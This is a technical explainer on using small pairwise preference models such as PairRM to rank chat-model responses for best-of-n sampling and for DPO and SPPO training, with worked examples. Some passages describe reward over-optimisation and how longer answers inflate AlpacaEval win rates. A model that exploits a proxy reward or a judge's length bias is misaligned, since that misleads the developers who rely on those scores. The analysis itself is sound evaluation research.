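# Ranking model responses with small preference models such as PairRM

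## What preference models are and what they are used for

A preference model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and one or more candidate responses and predicts which response people would prefer. Developers of large language models use preference models to choose among sampled answers and to label training data, mostly for open-ended work such as conversation, advice and writing, where a test suite can't check the response. In mathematics and programming, developers often have a better option. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how they reward a model directly for a correct final answer or for code that passes its tests.

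In a typical use, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, writes five answers to a prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 436 million parameters (about one-sixteenth the size), ranks them. The top and bottom answers go into a training set as a pair, and the middle three are discarded. After 20,000 prompts, the large model trains on these pairs, which makes it more likely to write answers like the top ones and less likely to write answers like the bottom ones. Snorkel AI, a company that sells tools for building training data, ran this process three times in early 2024 and released the result as a chat model.

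The *policy* is the language model in training, so called because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *reward model* is any model that scores responses by predicted human preference. The *ranker* is the reward model that orders the sampled responses, here PairRM.

### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

Each example in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual way to collect these examples. A model answers the same prompt twice, and a human labeller marks which answer they prefer, without scoring either one.

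Getting from verdicts to scores takes an assumption, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Since sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, A should win about 82% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the gap, so the probability stays the same. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores for different prompts are not comparable unless someone has deliberately made them comparable.

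To train a reward model, developers adjust the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the labellers' choices. For each triple, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the labeller chose A in the example above, the loss is 0.20. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training adjusts the two scores much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also divide the gap between the scores by a noise scale to account for how erratic labellers are. With a noise scale of 3, the same gap of 1.5 gives A only a 62% chance of being chosen.

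An ordinary reward model reads the prompt and one response, and outputs a score without seeing the other responses. A *pairwise preference model*, such as PairRM, reads the prompt and two responses together, and outputs which response it favours and how strongly. PairRM uses this design because, according to the model card for LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, comparing responses side by side can pick up subtle differences that scoring them separately would miss.

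Pairwise models can be less consistent than models that score each response separately. With separate scores, the gaps have to add up: if A leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 1.0, then A leads C by 2.5. As Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, this need not hold for a pairwise model, which can even produce a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They count this as an advantage, since psychologists have known since the 1960s that people's choices sometimes loop too. That is a fair description of people, but a loop is still a nuisance for someone who only wants the best and worst of five answers.

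### Best-of-n and KL divergence

The simplest use of a ranker is *best-of-n* sampling, which involves no training. The policy generates n responses, the ranker orders them, and the user sees only the first. This shifts the distribution of answers the user sees towards those the ranker scores highly, without changing the policy.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures the size of that tilt. Take a response from the new distribution, divide its probability there by its probability under the original policy, take the logarithm, and average over many responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero nats means that nothing has changed. For best-of-n there is a formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

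KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-5 sampling has a KL divergence of 0.81 nats from the original model, so the responses a user sees are, on a geometric average, about 2.2 times as likely as they were before. For best-of-16, the divergence is 1.84 nats. It grows slowly with the number of samples, and Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 per prompt to reach about 10 nats. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a fair measure of optimisation within one method but a poor one for comparing two methods.

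### The DPO loss

Best-of-n takes n times the computation for every answer, for as long as the model is in use. Training instead improves the policy itself, and is done once. The older way to do this is reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO nudges the policy towards higher scores. According to Wang and colleagues, this requires holding four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy of it, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect.

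*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) gets rid of the last two. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal as the reinforcement learning methods, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solve that equation for r, and the reward turns out to be β times the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What is left is a loss on the policy itself:

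loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the policy in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability under the reference copy. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. This effect is strongest on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

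DPO is meant to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but it can make both less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between their changes in log-probability relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69, because the policy and its reference copy are identical and both log-ratios are zero. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the rejected response has fallen by 11 nats and that of the chosen one by 1 nat. The gap is 10 and the loss drops to 0.31, so training appears to have succeeded, although the chosen response is now only 37% as likely as it was. Wu and colleagues raise this as an objection to DPO, citing earlier work in which DPO lowered the likelihood of rejected responses and barely changed that of chosen ones. Their own method, SPPO, sets a separate target for each response instead.

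DPO works the same way whether people or a model supplied the preference labels. Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind, but in the loop with Mistral and PairRM, the "chosen" response is the one PairRM ranked first.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

When a preference model replaces the labeller, a higher score may not mean that the policy's responses are better. The *proxy reward* is the score that training or selection increases, and the *gold reward* is the better measure of quality that it stands in for. With PairRM as the proxy, the gold reward would be something like the considered judgement of the people who use the chat model. The two diverge when the proxy is optimised hard. In *over-optimisation*, the proxy score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

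In the formal set-up of Aouad and colleagues, nobody observes the gold reward. That is realistic, but an experiment needs a reward it can measure. Gao and colleagues judged human labels too expensive, since measuring small effects at many points along a curve requires a great many of them. They instead used a large reward model of 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Aouad and colleagues used the same arrangement in 2026, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Such studies can show how a small model fails to match a large one's judgments, but not how closely the large model's judgments match people's.

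### Why use a small ranker

The number of comparisons is a good part of the reason for using small preference models. Five responses to a prompt make ten pairs (5 × 4 / 2), so 20,000 prompts require 200,000 comparisons per round, or 600,000 over three rounds. If the verdict can depend on which response comes first, a careful user runs each pair in both orders, which doubles the count. The documentation of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chat models, lists prices and times per 1,000 comparisons for several kinds of annotator. Multiplying these by 200 gives the cost and time for one round with each pair run once.

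| Annotator | Cost of 1,000 comparisons | Cost of 200,000 | Time for 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $300 | $60,000 | about 2,040 hours of labour |
| GPT-4 | $13.60 | $2,720 | about 81 hours |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $5.50 | $1,100 | 48 hours |
| Llama 3 70B | $0.40 | $80 | about 12 hours |

Human labelling at this scale takes one person a full working year per round, and the labels become outdated as soon as the policy changes and writes different answers. This makes human labelling impractical, at least for repeated rounds. The case against using a large model as judge is weaker than it often sounds. The $1,100 figure is based on 2023 and 2024 prices, and even then it was small compared with the other costs of a serious training project.

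The better arguments for a small ranker are about control. Developers can run it on their own hardware, build it for a narrow purpose, and use it in a live service that does best-of-n on every request, because it is fast enough. Snorkel AI told its business customers that a ranking model for, say, a company's own standards is easier to make than a large set of hand-written example answers, and that several such specialised rankers could steer a language model step by step. It demonstrated the approach with PairRM, a general-purpose ranker. Small rankers also have scientific appeal, since Wu and colleagues could present their gains as coming from a 0.4-billion-parameter model, with no GPT-4 in the training loop.

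### AlpacaEval 2.0 and its judge

Snorkel AI and Wu et al. both report their results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 fixed instructions. The tested model and GPT-4 Turbo each answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo then judges each pair of answers by outputting the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The *win rate* is the average of these probabilities over all 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself is 50% by construction.

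Human annotators and model judges both tend to prefer longer answers. When AlpacaEval's developers compared annotators with human majority verdicts, a single human agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time, and a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed 62.2% of the time. AlpacaEval's automatic judge also favors longer answers, which makes its rankings easy to manipulate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that when GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%, and when it was told to answer with as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%.

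The *length-controlled win rate* adjusts for differences in answer length. The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and recomputing the win rate gives an estimate of how the model would have done had its answers been as long as the baseline's. This narrows the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction is only partial. Claude 2.1 still moves from 18.2% to 30.3% between the concise and the detailed prompt, and the regression doesn't adjust for other stylistic biases, such as a preference for lists.

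Dubois and colleagues checked the result against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. Length control raised the rank correlation with the Arena across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, a suggestive improvement (p = 0.07). This is good evidence that length control ranks a varied set of chatbots roughly as people would. It is much weaker evidence that length control can correctly order two versions of one model whose scores are a few points apart, which is the comparison that matters when training a policy against a ranker.

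A win rate of 30% on AlpacaEval 2.0 means that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred the tested model's answers to its own about three times in ten. No human takes part in the scoring. AlpacaEval's documentation warns that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy, and that the benchmark should not replace human evaluation for decisions such as whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed the GPT-4 Turbo snapshot behind the benchmark for shutdown on 26 March 2026, and a user on the company's developer forum, replying to a *Deprecation notice*, reported that it was gone from the API. The published scores from 2024 remain comparable with one another, but developers can no longer use the same judge to score a new model.

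## How PairRM compares two responses and ranks a list

PairRM uses the design of PairRanker, which *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced to choose among the answers of eleven open-source chat models. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21% of 5,000 prompts, so a system that picked the best answer each time would do far better than any one model. The LLM-Blender project released PairRM on 10 November 2023.

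PairRanker and PairRM share an architecture, but PairRanker learned to predict an automatic similarity score, while PairRM learned from preference datasets and accepts much longer texts. Most of the published experiments on the design used PairRanker, whereas Snorkel AI and Wu and colleagues trained their chat models with PairRM, so readers can easily credit one model with the other's results.

### One comparison, step by step

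PairRM takes the prompt and two responses as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt comes first, then response A, then response B, each preceded by its own marker token. These markers are extra vocabulary items used only to show where each part begins.

The sequence goes through DeBERTa-v3-large, a text encoder from Microsoft that turns text into vectors and doesn't generate any. DeBERTa has the whole text from the start and uses bidirectional attention, which lets every token draw on every other. In a chat model, each token can draw only on earlier ones, because the later ones haven't been written yet. If response A dates a battle to 1066 and response B dates it to 1067, the two years can affect each other's vectors directly, and the question affects both.

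DeBERTa produces a vector for every token, but the ranker keeps only the three at the markers. By the last layer, the vector at each marker has picked up information from the rest of the sequence and can stand for its part of the text. The ranker joins the prompt's vector to response A's and passes the result through a small scoring head, which outputs a number a. It does the same with the prompt's vector and response B's, using the same head, and gets a number b. In PairRanker, the head is a five-layer perceptron. Jiang and colleagues also tried leaving out the prompt's vector and averaging over all the tokens, and got the best results from the version described here. The final output is the difference:

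s(A,B) = a − b

A positive value means A is better. LLM-Blender gives two examples. For the prompt "hello!", PairRM compares "hi!" with an insult and outputs 1.90. For "I love you!", it compares "I hate you!" with "I love you, too!" and outputs −1.25.

Both a and b depend on the whole pair. Response A can get one number when paired with B and a different one when paired with C, because its vector also depends on the other response.

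### The training loss

Each training example is a pair with a known winner. The loss pushes the winner's number up and the loser's down:

loss = −log sigmoid(winner's number) − log(1 − sigmoid(loser's number))

If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser scores −0.3, the loss is 0.82. If those scores are swapped, the loss is 2.32. The formula in the body of the paper includes only the winner's term. That can't be the whole loss, because a network could bring it close to zero by giving every response a very high score. The appendix names the loss as binary cross-entropy, which also includes the loser's term.

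Under this loss, treating the Bradley-Terry sigmoid of s(A,B) as a probability overstates the confidence. If labellers prefer A to B with probability p, the loss is lowest when a equals the log-odds of p and b equals minus that, so the difference is twice the log-odds. A score of 1.90 then corresponds to a 72% chance that A wins, while the sigmoid gives 87%. LLM-Blender's model cards don't give the loss for PairRM, so this may not apply exactly. The overstatement doesn't affect a ranking, since halving every score doesn't change the order.

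Training PairRanker took only two days on one GPU. Eleven candidates and a reference answer give 66 possible pairs per prompt, but Jiang and colleagues found that sampling five pairs per prompt was enough.

### Order effects

PairRM should prefer the same response whether it compares A with B or B with A, but its architecture doesn't guarantee this. DeBERTa encodes the position of each token, so the ranker can learn to favour whichever response comes first. To discourage this, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the two responses within each training pair. The first response is then the better one only half the time, so favouring it doesn't help during training.

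Shuffling reduces the effect of response order but doesn't eliminate it. PairRanker picked the same winner in both orders more than 90% of the time. Five responses form ten pairs, so at 90% agreement, reversing the order would change the winner of one pair on average. The 90% figure comes from tests of PairRanker on older tasks such as news summaries, and LLM-Blender reports no equivalent figure for PairRM.

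Running both orders and subtracting the scores removes a constant position bias. Suppose that s(A,B) = 2.0 and s(B,A) = −1.0. A leads by 1.5 on average, and coming first adds 0.5. The difference, 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0, is twice A's real lead, and the 0.5 cancels. The second run can decide the verdict for a close pair. If A's real lead were 0.3 and the bonus for coming first were the same, the scores would be 0.8 and 0.2. Both are positive, so each response wins when it comes first, and the result of a single run would depend only on the order.

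### What PairRanker learned and how well it ranked

Jiang and colleagues trained and tested PairRanker on MixInstruct, a dataset they made from 110,000 instructions. They used 100,000 for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. Eleven models, including Vicuna, Open Assistant and Alpaca, answered every instruction. Each instruction also came with a reference answer.

PairRanker's training labels came from BARTScore, an automatic measure that uses a language model to estimate how well a text matches a reference. The answer with the higher BARTScore counted as the winner. The scoring head can predict several such measures at once and average them, but LLM-Blender's released version of PairRanker uses only BARTScore.

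For the test, ChatGPT compared all 55 pairs of answers to each instruction and could declare a tie. Each answer's rank was based on its number of wins. Jiang and colleagues provide these verdicts for 4,771 of the 5,000 test instructions, or about 262,000 comparisons.

| Method | Correlation with ChatGPT's ranking | Average rank of its answer (1 is best) | Answer in ChatGPT's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
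| Random choice | 0.00 | 6.14 | 29% |
| Always Open Assistant | – | 3.90 | 52% |
| BARTScore, with the reference answer | 38.49 | 3.69 | 57% |
| SummaReranker | 41.13 | 3.66 | 58% |
| SimCLS | 39.89 | 3.50 | 61% |
| PairRanker | 46.98 | 3.20 | 65% |

The correlations are Pearson correlations multiplied by 100. SummaReranker and SimCLS are earlier rankers that score each answer separately. PairRanker did best in all three columns, though a correlation of 0.47 still leaves a lot of disagreement with ChatGPT.

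PairRanker's choices also ranked higher than those of BARTScore, the metric it was trained on, even though only BARTScore uses the reference answer. A likely reason is that BARTScore's errors on individual pairs are partly random. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn across 100,000 prompts, so PairRanker learns the more regular part of the signal, which is closer to quality. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

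PairRanker did worse than Open Assistant alone on one measure. Its choice was at least as good as Vicuna's answer on 55% of the instructions, compared with 63% for Open Assistant. The complete LLM-Blender system adds a second model, with 3 billion parameters, that fuses the top three answers into a new one. This raised the share to 71% and improved the average rank to 3.01. The ranking step accounted for 0.70 of the total 0.89 improvement in average rank over Open Assistant.

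The test measures agreement with ChatGPT and is weak evidence of what people prefer. Jiang and colleagues couldn't afford a large human evaluation, and ChatGPT in 2023 was a much weaker judge than GPT-4. OpenAI's models had also written about 93% of the reference answers in the source datasets, so PairRanker learned to favour answers that resembled ChatGPT's or GPT-4's, and ChatGPT then judged the results. The comparison among rankers is more reliable than the absolute figures, because ChatGPT also judged the two rival rankers that learned from examples.

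Evidence that comparing responses side by side helps also comes from older tasks, where the texts are short and the candidates differ by only a few words. On news summaries averaging 70 words, PairRanker's choices improved the standard word-overlap score by 6.35%, and SummaReranker's improved it by 5.83%. On Chinese-to-English translation, with sentences of about 31 words, the gains were 6.12% and 0.57%. On a task of writing one short sentence from a list of concepts, PairRanker gained 2.45% and SummaReranker lost 1.23%. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that short candidates are too similar to distinguish by scoring each one separately. The results fit that explanation, although the three tasks differ in much besides length. They also suggest that side-by-side comparison may help less with a chat model's long answers than with single sentences.

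### PairRM's training data

For PairRM, LLM-Blender replaced the BARTScore labels with six preference datasets. LLM-Blender describes all six as human-preference data. That is true of four.

| Dataset | What it compares | Who or what chose the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize from Feedback (OpenAI) | Summaries, mainly of Reddit posts | People |
| WebGPT Comparisons (OpenAI) | Long answers written with the help of web search | People |
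| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Assistant replies, for helpfulness or harmlessness | People |
| Chatbot Arena Conversations (LMSYS) | Replies from two anonymous chat models | Visitors to the website |
| UltraFeedback (OpenBMB) | Replies from several chat models | GPT-4 |
| A synthetic instruction set (uploaded by Dahoas) | Replies written by models | Probably no person |

UltraFeedback's labels are scores that GPT-4 gave to other models' replies. EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a small reward model trained on the same dataset, comes with a warning that its preferences are AI feedback with a known bias towards length and elaboration. For the synthetic set, LLM-Blender's two model cards for PairRM name different datasets by the same uploader. Both datasets have "synthetic" in their names, and in such data the preferred reply is usually the one from the stronger model.

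PairRM learned partly from GPT-4, so Wu and colleagues' chat model was indirectly influenced by GPT-4's preferences even though they didn't use GPT-4 directly in training. The model cards don't give the proportions of PairRM's training mixture, so it's hard to tell how much of its behaviour comes from people. AlpacaEval 2.0's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is closely related to GPT-4, so some of the agreement between PairRM and that benchmark may come from shared preferences.

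The developer maywell, who retrained the model in *Better Implementation of PairRM*, also found a fair number of empty responses in the data and removed them.

### How much of a response PairRM takes in

PairRanker could handle 128 tokens of prompt and 128 of each response. That was enough for MixInstruct, whose reference answers average 66 tokens. PairRM's model card lists limits of 1,224 tokens for the prompt, 412 for each response and 2,048 in total.

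The figure of 412 looks like a cap on response length, but in the code it is closer to a guaranteed minimum. The version that LLM-Blender published for the Hugging Face software library first cuts the prompt to 1,224 tokens. It then divides whatever is left of the 2,048 equally between the two responses:

tokens per response = (2,048 − tokens in the prompt) / 2, rounded down

A prompt of 50 tokens leaves 999 tokens for each response. This limit falls to 412 only when the prompt has 1,224 tokens or more. Both responses always have the same limit, so a long response can't use the space that a short one leaves empty.

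Chat models often answer an open-ended question in 2,000 to 2,700 characters. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is 500 to 675 tokens.

| Length of prompt | Room for each response | Share of a 2,000-character answer | Share of a 2,700-character answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 999 tokens | All | All |
| 700 tokens | 674 tokens | All | Almost all |
| 1,000 tokens | 524 tokens | All | 78% |
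| 1,224 tokens or more | 412 tokens | 82% | 61% |

PairRM therefore receives the whole answer for most everyday questions. Truncation starts to matter when the user pastes in a document of about 3,000 characters. It is unclear whether LLM-Blender's original software package, which many developers use instead, truncates text in the same way. LLM-Blender describes the two versions' results as exactly the same, but its example uses messages of only a few words, which are too short to be truncated. If the package treats 412 as a fixed cap, the last row of the table applies to every prompt.

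The code cuts over-long text from the end, so the ranker can lose a response's conclusion. It could not distinguish two solutions that differ only in a last paragraph that was cut, or tell an answer that breaks off mid-sentence past the limit from a finished one. Cutting a prompt can be worse, because the user's latest question is usually at the end. maywell objected that cutting the end of an over-long conversation can cause serious problems. The retrained version cuts old conversation from the beginning instead, and allows 3,370 tokens in total.

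Conversations with several turns are more likely to exceed the length limits. To compare two of them, LLM-Blender builds the prompt from the user's messages, which must be the same in both, and puts a numbered placeholder where each assistant reply was. It joins the replies from one conversation, numbered to match, into response A and those from the other into response B. Five replies of 1,000 characters each come to about 1,250 tokens, which is more than PairRM can take even when the prompt is short, so the comparison would leave out the last one or two replies.

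### From pairwise scores to a ranking

PairRM outputs a number for one pair at a time, and a developer with five responses needs an order. Take three responses with these scores, where the row gives the response that comes first in the input:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | – | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| B first | −1.0 | – | 0.5 |
| C first | 0.4 | −0.5 | – |

The ranker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and swapping the order of the responses in each pair doesn't change these results. Jiang and colleagues offer three ways to choose a response from such results.

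*MaxLogits* adds up each response's scores when it comes first, then subtracts the scores of the others when they come first against it:

MaxLogits(A) = [s(A,B) − s(B,A)] + [s(A,C) − s(C,A)] = 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4

B's total is −3.0 + 1.0 = −2.0, and C's is −1.0 + 0.6 = −0.4. The order is A, C, B. A ranks first because it beats B by a large margin and loses to C by a small one.

*MaxWins* counts the comparisons each response wins, regardless of margin. Each of the three responses beats one other response in both orders, so each has two wins and all three tie.

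The *bubble pass* shuffles the responses and goes through the list once, comparing the current best with the next response and keeping the winner. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In the order A, B, C, A beats B and then loses to C, so the result is C. The order B, C, A gives A, and C, A, B gives B. In a loop of three, the result depends on the random shuffle because the last response always wins. It meets only the winner of the first comparison, which is the one response it can beat.

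| Method | Runs of the model for N responses | N = 5 | N = 11 | Best response in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogits | N(N − 1) | 20 | 110 | A |
| MaxWins | N(N − 1) | 20 | 110 | Three-way tie |
| Bubble pass | 2(N − 1) | 8 | 20 | Whichever comes last |

The bubble pass makes N − 1 comparisons, each in both orders, so its formula has a factor of two. It saves a great deal of computation on long lists, but it finds only the best response. A developer who also needs the worst response to make a training pair has to run a second pass that keeps the loser of each comparison, which removes most of the saving for five responses. The MaxLogits runs are also independent, so a GPU can process them together, while each step of the bubble pass needs the winner of the previous step.

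The results in the paper's appendix hardly support Jiang and colleagues' description of MaxLogits, the default, as "much better" than MaxWins. On news summaries, the word-overlap score was 44.56 without a ranker, 47.39 with MaxLogits, and 47.29 with either MaxWins or the bubble pass. The bubble pass therefore gave 96% of the gain with a small fraction of the runs. When the task was to write a sentence from a list of concepts, the bubble pass was slightly ahead on one of the two measures. Jiang and colleagues recommend it when speed is important. I expect the choice of method to matter more for chat answers of similar quality, but the appendix covers only the older tasks.

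A compromise is to run several bubble passes, shuffling the responses differently each time, and keep the response that wins most often. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, this did well with few comparisons, but MaxLogits overtook it as the number of comparisons grew.

For developers who need one number per response, the project's software has a method that takes less compute. It compares every response with a single reference response, by default the longest in the list, and uses the resulting score as a reward. In the example, the choice of reference determines the ranking. If the reference scores zero against itself, C comes first when A is the reference, A comes first when B is, and B comes first when C is.

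Even with the full table of scores, a ranker captures only part of the improvement available in a list. Jiang and colleagues tested their rankers on answers from GPT-3 and compared the gains with those from always choosing the candidate closest to the reference answer. PairRanker with MaxLogits captured 34% of the possible gain on summaries, 36% on writing sentences from concepts and 22% on translation. It is encouraging that the rankers worked at all, since they were not trained on GPT-3's outputs.

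A ranker's performance depends on the quality of the candidates it trains on. The summarising model wrote unusually good summaries of articles it had already trained on, and a ranker that learned from those summaries did badly on ordinary ones. To avoid this, the team trained two copies of the summarising model, each on half the articles, and had each copy summarise the other half. A policy in training causes a similar problem for its ranker, because the policy's answers move away from the kind the ranker learned from.

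### When the scores form a loop

The gaps between separate scores have to add up, so no set of separate scores can reproduce the loop in the example. Separate scores also restrict the gaps when there is no loop. With five responses, the four gaps between neighbours in the list determine the other six, while a pairwise model can set all ten independently.

Averaged over the two orders, A leads B by 1.5, B leads C by 0.5, and C leads A by 0.3. These leads add up to 2.3 around the loop, whereas they would always add up to zero if each response were scored separately. The separate scores that best fit these leads by least squares are 0.40 for A, −0.33 for B and −0.07 for C, which are the MaxLogits totals divided by six. In general, MaxLogits gives each response its best-fitting score, multiplied by 2N, and discards whatever in the table doesn't fit. Here it ranks C above B, even though the ranker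 preferred B to C in both orders.

Whether this loses anything of value depends on why the loop is there. It can be a correct description of what people want. Suppose A is the most accurate answer, B the friendliest and C the shortest, and three readers weigh these qualities differently:

| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
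| Third | C | A | B |

Each reader is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A ranker trained on their pooled votes would be right to output a loop, and giving each response a single score would contradict the majority on at least one pair. PairRM's training data pools the choices of many people and GPT-4, so it could well contain such loops. One person can also produce a loop by judging accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next.

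Loops also arise from error. If three responses are equally good and the ranker in effect picks the winner of each pair at random, two of the eight possible outcomes (25%) are loops. With five responses and ten random picks, the chance of at least one loop is 88%. PairRM does better than chance, but samples from one policy for one prompt are often close in quality, and such pairs are harder to judge. PairRanker was more accurate on pairs further apart in rank.

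The size of the scores can hint at whether a loop reflects human preferences or an error by the ranker. In the example, C beats A by only 0.4 and 0.2, so a small error on that pair would be enough to turn an ordinary ranking of A, B, C into a loop. A loop with three large leads would be harder to dismiss, but it wouldn't prove that human preferences form a loop, because a ranker can give a large lead to the wrong response. For instance, it may have learned to favour bulleted lists in one kind of comparison and long explanations in another. Settling the question would require collecting human votes on the same three pairs and checking for the same loop.

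Jiang and colleagues don't report how often PairRanker's preferences form loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or whether people's preferences form loops on the same answers. Pairwise models can represent such loops, which is an advantage in principle, but without that count there is little evidence that PairRM benefits from it. The methods that use PairRM mostly remove the loops by averaging scores. MaxLogits does this, and so do Wu and colleagues, who average each response's scores over five samples. A developer who runs the full table of comparisons can count the loops before averaging, without running the model again.

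## How ranked responses are turned into training data

After a ranker orders five responses, a developer must decide which to train on and whether to use the size of the gaps between them. Snorkel AI used only the order, while Wu and colleagues also used the gaps.

### Snorkel AI's recipe

Snorkel AI (2024) trained its chat model in rounds, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. In each round, the current model generated five responses to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and PairRM ranked them. Snorkel AI then trained the model with DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked responses to each prompt.

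The trained policy then generates responses to a different set of 20,000 prompts for the next round. Over three rounds, the policies generate 300,000 responses and train on 120,000 of them, in 60,000 pairs.

*UltraFeedback* has about 64,000 prompts from sources such as ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Each prompt comes with four answers from different chat models, but Snorkel AI used only the prompts. It used PairRM as released because the company was targeting AlpacaEval, a general-purpose benchmark.

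A policy trained with DPO can rank responses without a separate ranker, because β times the log-ratio between the policy and its reference copy works as a score, called the implicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this score with a separately trained reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with DPO, which raised its length-controlled win rate from 5.88% to 10.09%, and then ran two more rounds on new prompts. The win rate reached 11.13% with the implicit reward as the ranker and 13.86% with the separate reward model. This is one small model, but the result fits their wider finding that the implicit reward loses more accuracy on unfamiliar data.

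Developers still use the recipe in late 2026, with other rankers. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese research project, the developers sampled four responses per prompt and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. As the ranker, they used gpt-oss-120b, a large language model, which they prompted to score each response's helpfulness as a whole number from 1 to 10. They also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy would not simply learn to write longer responses.

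### How SPPO uses the size of a win

Wu and colleagues kept Snorkel AI's prompts, sampling and ranker, but replaced the DPO loss with SPPO. SPPO is based on a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the preference model picks the winner. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy exists even when preferences form a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in which case it samples from the responses in the loop.

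SPPO first needs a ranking. PairRM compares each response with all K = 5 samples, and the average of its scores decides the top and bottom response. SPPO then needs a win rate for each response. Wu and colleagues turn every PairRM score into a probability with the Bradley-Terry sigmoid, and average the probabilities:

win rate(A) = [P(A beats A) + P(A beats B) + … + P(A beats E)] / 5

A's comparison with itself counts as one half, so with five samples a win rate can only lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

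The sigmoid may overstate PairRM's confidence, which would affect SPPO because it uses the probabilities themselves and not just the order of the responses. The exaggeration would be proportionally largest for close comparisons, giving them too much weight relative to clear wins.

Each round should change the policy as follows:

π_next(y) = π(y) × exp(η × win rate(y)) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gave to response y at the start of the round, η sets the size of the step, and Z rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses that win more often gain probability at the expense of those that win less often. Taking logarithms gives a target for each response separately:

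log(π_next(y) / π(y)) = η × win rate(y) − log Z

Z is the same kind of intractable sum that cancels out in DPO. SPPO instead replaces log Z with η/2 and trains the policy to hit the resulting target, with a squared loss:

loss = [ log(π_new(y) / π(y)) − η × (win rate(y) − 1/2) ]²

Training should raise the probability of a response that wins more than half its comparisons, lower it for one that wins fewer than half, and leave it unchanged for one that wins exactly half.

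### One prompt worked through

Suppose the policy writes five answers to "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?", and the answers have these invented win rates. The table gives the targets for η = 1, which makes the numbers easy to read, and for η = 1,000, the value Wu and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Response | Win rate | Target change in log-probability, η = 1 | Probability multiplied by | Target change, η = 1,000 | Use in DPO |
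|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.30 | 1.35 | +300 | Chosen |
| B | 0.62 | +0.12 | 1.13 | +120 | None |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | None |
| D | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.87 | −140 | None |
| E | 0.22 | −0.28 | 0.76 | −280 | Rejected |

From this table, DPO uses only the fact that A ranked above E. If A's win rate were 0.52 and E's were 0.48, DPO would train on the same pair, and the training signal would be just as strong. SPPO's targets would shrink from +300 and −280 to +20 and −20.

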